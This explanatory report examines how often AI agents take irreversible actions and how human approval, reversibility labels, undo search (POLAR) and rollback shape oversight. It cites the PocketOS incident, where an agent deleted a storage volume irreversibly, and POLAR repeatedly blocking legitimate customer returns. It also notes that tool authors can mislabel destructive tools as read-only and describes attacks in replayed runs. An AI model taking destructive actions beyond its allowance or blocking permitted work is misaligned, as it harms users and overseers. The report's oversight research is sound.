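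She has to decide before the first undo window closes. If the hotel allows free cancellation for 48 hours, the airline for 24 and the car rental firm for six, she has six hours to reject the whole trip without a fee. If her review delay is exponentially distributed with a mean of four hours, as earlier, the chance that she decides in time is about 78%. If the agent chose a rental firm that allowed 24 hours, the chance would rise to more than 99%.

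Waiting for her can also hold up other work, because Atomix prevents later transactions on the same reservations from committing first. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend making each transaction the smallest piece of work whose effects belong together. For a travel agent, that might be one customer's trip rather than a whole day's bookings. Smaller transactions are also quicker to read, though a reviewer who sees only one trip won't notice that the agent has booked the same room for two customers.

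Cordon ties each approval to one action, one destination and a limited time, so allowing one message to the team chat doesn't allow the next. If the computer crashes while a command is running and Cordon can't determine how far the command got, a person has to review it manually. Cordon doesn't resend an outside message unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed, so someone may have to call the hotel and ask whether it received the booking.

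## How many agent actions cannot be undone, and how undo changes supervision

A company can reserve human approval for irreversible actions only if those actions are rare enough to check and somebody can identify them beforehand. In 2026, Anthropic estimated how often agents built on its models take irreversible actions, and Waghmare and Sufi counted how many of the tools available to agents can be used to take them. Their figures are far apart, mainly because Anthropic counted calls rather than tools.

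### One call in 125

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made in late 2025 and early 2026 by agents that use Claude through its public API. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval.

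Claude assigned these labels because privacy limits kept the researchers from inspecting the calls. It saw the instructions and conversation leading up to each call, but Anthropic couldn't link separate requests into whole runs, so Claude judged each call without knowing what the run led to. Claude may not be able to tell from the conversation whether a deleted record has a backup. Some of the calls came from tests and simulations, which Claude couldn't reliably distinguish from real work.

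The researchers checked a set of labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it labeled no person as involved, but it sometimes labeled a person as involved when none was. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, because a customer may have someone review the agent's work in a part of its system that Anthropic can't see.

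Even if the 73% figure were exact, we couldn't tell from it whether anyone checked the irreversible calls. The other 27% is about 270,000 calls, which could include all 8,000 irreversible ones.

Nearly half the calls came from software engineering. Anthropic sampled calls rather than tasks, so a coding agent that edits files hundreds of times counts for much more than an agent that finishes in three calls. The rate of irreversible calls could be much higher than average outside software engineering. If only 0.1% of the software calls were irreversible, for example, the rate for all other calls would have to be about 1.5%. In Canale and Soulis's simulated shop, about a quarter of the steps in the failed runs were irreversible.

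### One tool in five

Waghmare and Sufi's registry lists 536 tools and labels 115 of them (21%) irreversible. Most of the others only read or display something, so irreversible tools make up 57% of the 203 that change anything.

A count of tools gives each one the same weight, however often agents use it. Suppose an agent has five tools and only the one that sends email is irreversible. That is 20% of its tools, but if the agent sends one email for every 124 other calls, only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible.

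The registry also labels each tool by the broadest effect it can have. A tool that can run any change to a database is labeled "irreversible", even if an agent mostly uses it to correct spelling in a table with good backups. The labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance, and they cover a selection of tools that isn't random.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public tools and estimated their use from downloads. Software tools made up 67% of the collection but 90% of downloads. The share of usage going to tools that act, rather than read or analyze, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

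A download doesn't show that an agent ever called the tool, and most of the action tools do things like editing files, which people can often reverse. Still, given the trend, the 0.8% figure may not stay accurate. Stein attributes the growth to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These are especially hard to label, because the same mouse click can open a menu or confirm a payment.

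### From one call to a whole task

Someone who delegates a task wants to know whether anything in it will be irreversible. If each call had a 0.8% chance, independently of the others, the chance that a task of 200 calls included at least one irreversible call would be

1 − (1 − 0.008)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

But irreversible calls probably cluster in certain tasks, because an agent that sends invoices does so repeatedly, while one that tidies code may never send anything. Suppose 100 tasks make 200 calls each, and 160 of the 20,000 calls are irreversible. If those 160 are scattered at random, about 80 tasks contain at least one. If they all come from ten tasks that send 16 emails each, only those ten do.

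So 80% is probably too high, though nobody can say by how much without data on whole tasks. The true figure could also be higher, because if every agent finished by emailing a report to a customer, every task would contain an irreversible call.

These tasks average 1.6 irreversible calls each. At half a minute per approval, a person would need 48 seconds to check those in an average task and 100 minutes to check all 200 irreversible calls. Anthropic opposes rules that require a person to approve every action, because they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. A rule limited to irreversible actions would remove most of that friction if the software could recognize those calls before they ran.

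### Who should label an action

The people who write a tool know what it does. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent use programs written by other companies. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes four hints that a tool's author can attach:

- whether the tool only reads
- whether its changes are destructive or merely add something
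- whether repeating a call with the same inputs is safe
- whether the tool deals with an open-ended outside world, such as the web

If the author leaves any of the four fields blank, the standard defaults to the more dangerous answer. But none of them records whether someone can undo the action. Sending an email adds a message and destroys nothing, so the author could truthfully mark it as non-destructive. Deleting a storage volume is destructive even when the provider keeps the data for 48 hours.

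A tool's author can also lie, for instance by marking a tool that deletes files as read-only. The standard therefore requires the software that connects an agent to its tools to treat hints as unreliable unless they come from a trusted source. Many authors leave the hints out, and some of the connecting software doesn't strictly apply the cautious assumptions. The Model Context Protocol blog recommends using hints to decide when to show a warning, and relying on sandboxes or network controls for guarantees.

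Waghmare and Sufi tested how much information the hints lose. They translated each set of hints into one of their five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), and compared the result with the registry. Of the 481 tools for which they could do this, 118 got a different class from the one in the registry. The table compares these results with Sufi's own AI-assisted ratings, which matched the registry on 75 of 148 tools.

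| Registry label | Tools where the hints gave the same class | Tools where Sufi gave the same class |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
| R1, restorable | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| R2, compensable | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| R3, hard to recover | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4, irreversible | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |

Both comparisons show fairly good agreement at the two ends and very little in the three middle classes, where the hints matched 10 of 80 tools and Sufi matched 17 of 80. The hints can't express compensation, so they missed every tool in R2. This is a problem for after-the-fact review because the middle classes contain the changes that a reviewer may still be able to reverse or repair.

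Following the hints instead of the registry would change whether a person must approve calls to 61 tools, adding approval for 41 and removing it for 20. Ten tools labeled irreversible in the registry came with a read-only hint. These differences don't prove that the hints are wrong, because the registry's labels are unverified.

Sufi's ratings don't verify them either. At least one of the AI suggestions behind his ratings overlooked an option that makes a search tool write a file. His sample also had a far larger share of tools from the middle classes than the registry does. If his ratings held for each class as a whole, he would agree with about 74% of the registry, not 51%. But when he disagreed, he usually chose a worse class. On the same assumption, his judgment alone would raise the share of tools counted as irreversible from 21% to about 31%.

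Probably no single party should assign the labels. Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, knew that its programming interface deleted volumes immediately, but PocketOS was better placed to know that its latest full copy elsewhere was three months old. A provider can declare what a call does and for how long the provider can reverse it. The company using the agent then has to check whether its own backups and permissions allow recovery, and treat the action as irreversible until it has checked.

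### Searching for a way back

POLAR, the program by Kang and colleagues, looks for an undo sequence just before each change and blocks the change if it finds no adequate one. Its decisions can therefore depend on the current state of a booking or an order, unlike fixed labels.

The researchers tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and business, with and without POLAR. On the airline tasks, which were scored from 0 to 1, POLAR raised the average scores of four models by 0.11 to 0.18. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, went from 0.29 to 0.47. The two models that scored highest without POLAR scored lower with it.

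In the shop, POLAR lowered the scores of five of the six models. The score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR stopped this model 150 times from processing returns of delivered goods, because the hand-written rules count a return as an effect outside the system. Some of those customers were probably entitled to return their goods, but a program that checks only reversibility can't detect that.

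Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. In a separate test with one small model, the researchers restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline rules contain none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change, yet the average score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. An agent that often changes the wrong booking may do better simply because it changes fewer bookings.

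Kang and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't measure prevented harm. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls, and nobody labeled them as harmful or harmless. In 910 cases it found no acceptable undo sequence, and in another 833 the rules listed an outside effect. POLAR also depends on hand-written rules, and an omission in them can make it block a legitimate change or allow a harmful one.

### Better labels didn't mean fewer requests

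Labeling is meant to let software ask people for approval only when an action is dangerous. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by replaying the records of 2,158 earlier agent runs and counting how often different rules would have required approval. Their session guard, described earlier, treats a web request as a possible leak once the agent has read data.

| When the software asks | Requests in 1,209 runs without an attack | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 |
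|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Under the session guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| Under the guard, with web requests treated as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 18 |

The guard didn't reduce the work of approving harmless actions. The guard and the simple write rule both averaged about 1.6 approval requests per run, and in 1,196 of the 1,209 runs they made the same number of requests. The guard made 13 more requests than the write rule in tasks with a simulated team chat and four fewer in simulated office work.

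This happened because the guard sends a request for every action in R2, R3 and R4, and most writes in these tests were in those classes. Saving a copy before a file edit, so that the edit counted as restorable, removed only one request from the runs without an attack. A company that wants fewer requests has to make more of its agent's actions restorable or accept the risk of asking less often. The high-severity rule triggered requests 43% less often than the write rule, but it paused only half as many harmful actions.

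All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and the researchers classified the tools by hand. The 29 cases exclude 18 successful attacks in which the researchers couldn't identify the action responsible.

Approval fatigue can also weaken the benefit of a pause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the coding agent accept 93% of permission requests. This figure doesn't measure mistakes, since most of those requests may be reasonable.

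### Does easy undo make people careless?

Chan and colleagues worried in January 2025 that rollback could create moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else bears the consequences of their mistakes. If rollback is readily available, developers have less reason to build good oversight into their agents, and users have less reason to watch what the agents do. Whoever runs the rollback service then has to deal with the resulting failures.

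Suppose a developer can add a check that costs $2 per task and catches a mistake that would otherwise occur in 1% of tasks and cost $1,000. Without rollback, leaving out the check costs the developer an average of $10 per task, so the check is worth having. If a cloud provider then offers free restoration that removes 95% of the harm, the average loss without the check falls to $0.50 per task, and the developer drops the check.

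If each restoration takes $300 of the provider's staff time, that decision costs the provider $3 per task. Together, the two companies lose $3.50 per task to avoid spending $2. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance terms such as premiums, deductibles or shared payments as a remedy. If the provider charged $200 per restoration, leaving out the $2 check would cost the developer an average of $2.50 per task, so the developer would keep it.

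Less supervision is sometimes the right choice, though. If a restoration costs the provider only $20, dropping the check costs the two companies a total of $0.70 per task, which is less than the $2 they would spend on the check.

Carelessness can also cancel the benefit of better recovery. Suppose reviewers notice 80% of mistakes like the $1,000 one in the earlier calculation, and always decide in time. If they can recover half of the harm, the average remaining loss is $600. If better undo lets them recover 95%, the loss falls to $240, as long as they stay equally attentive. If they relax and notice only 60%, the loss is $430. At 40% it is $620, slightly more than before the company improved its undo.

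In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model decides whether many of the agent's actions may go ahead. Anthropic exempts file edits inside the user's project from this check, partly because version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code, lets people review the edits later. This seems a sensible use of a reviewer's time if the project's history contains the version she would need to restore. The exemption shows that being able to review and reverse a change can alter how a company supervises an agent, but not whether users then review the edits.

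### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's usage study offers some evidence about what users do. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. If people were simply losing interest, they should also have interrupted the agent less. But interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

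Anthropic interprets these figures as showing that experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when needed. New users rarely interrupt because they have already approved each action. On this view, supervision depends on whether a person is in a position to intervene, not on how many actions she approves.

This is some evidence against the simplest worry, that people who stop approving actions also stop watching. It doesn't show whether undo makes people careless, because the study compared users by experience and not by whether they could undo the agent's actions. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so new users may approve each action only because they haven't changed the settings. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed at the start from those who gave up after ten.

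An interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a mistake. Claude itself classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help.

The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of the agent's work steps run without intervening. Those steps may have needed no intervention, but the data can't show how many mistakes users missed. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The number of interventions can therefore fall because people have less to correct, or rise because they are attempting more.

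An interruption, such as pressing a stop button, can come too late. Someone watching the screen during the nine-second deletion at PocketOS might not have understood it before it was over. A person can intervene in an irreversible call only if the software waits for her before making it.

The worry about moral hazard also concerns developers, but the study measured users. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning teams to have dependable undo or none, then comparing how often people check the agent's work, how many mistakes they notice and how much harm remains. They would also have to measure the burden on whoever carries out the restorations. The test should include work such as payments and customer email, because Claude Code's users mostly write software, which they can test and compare before anyone else relies on it.
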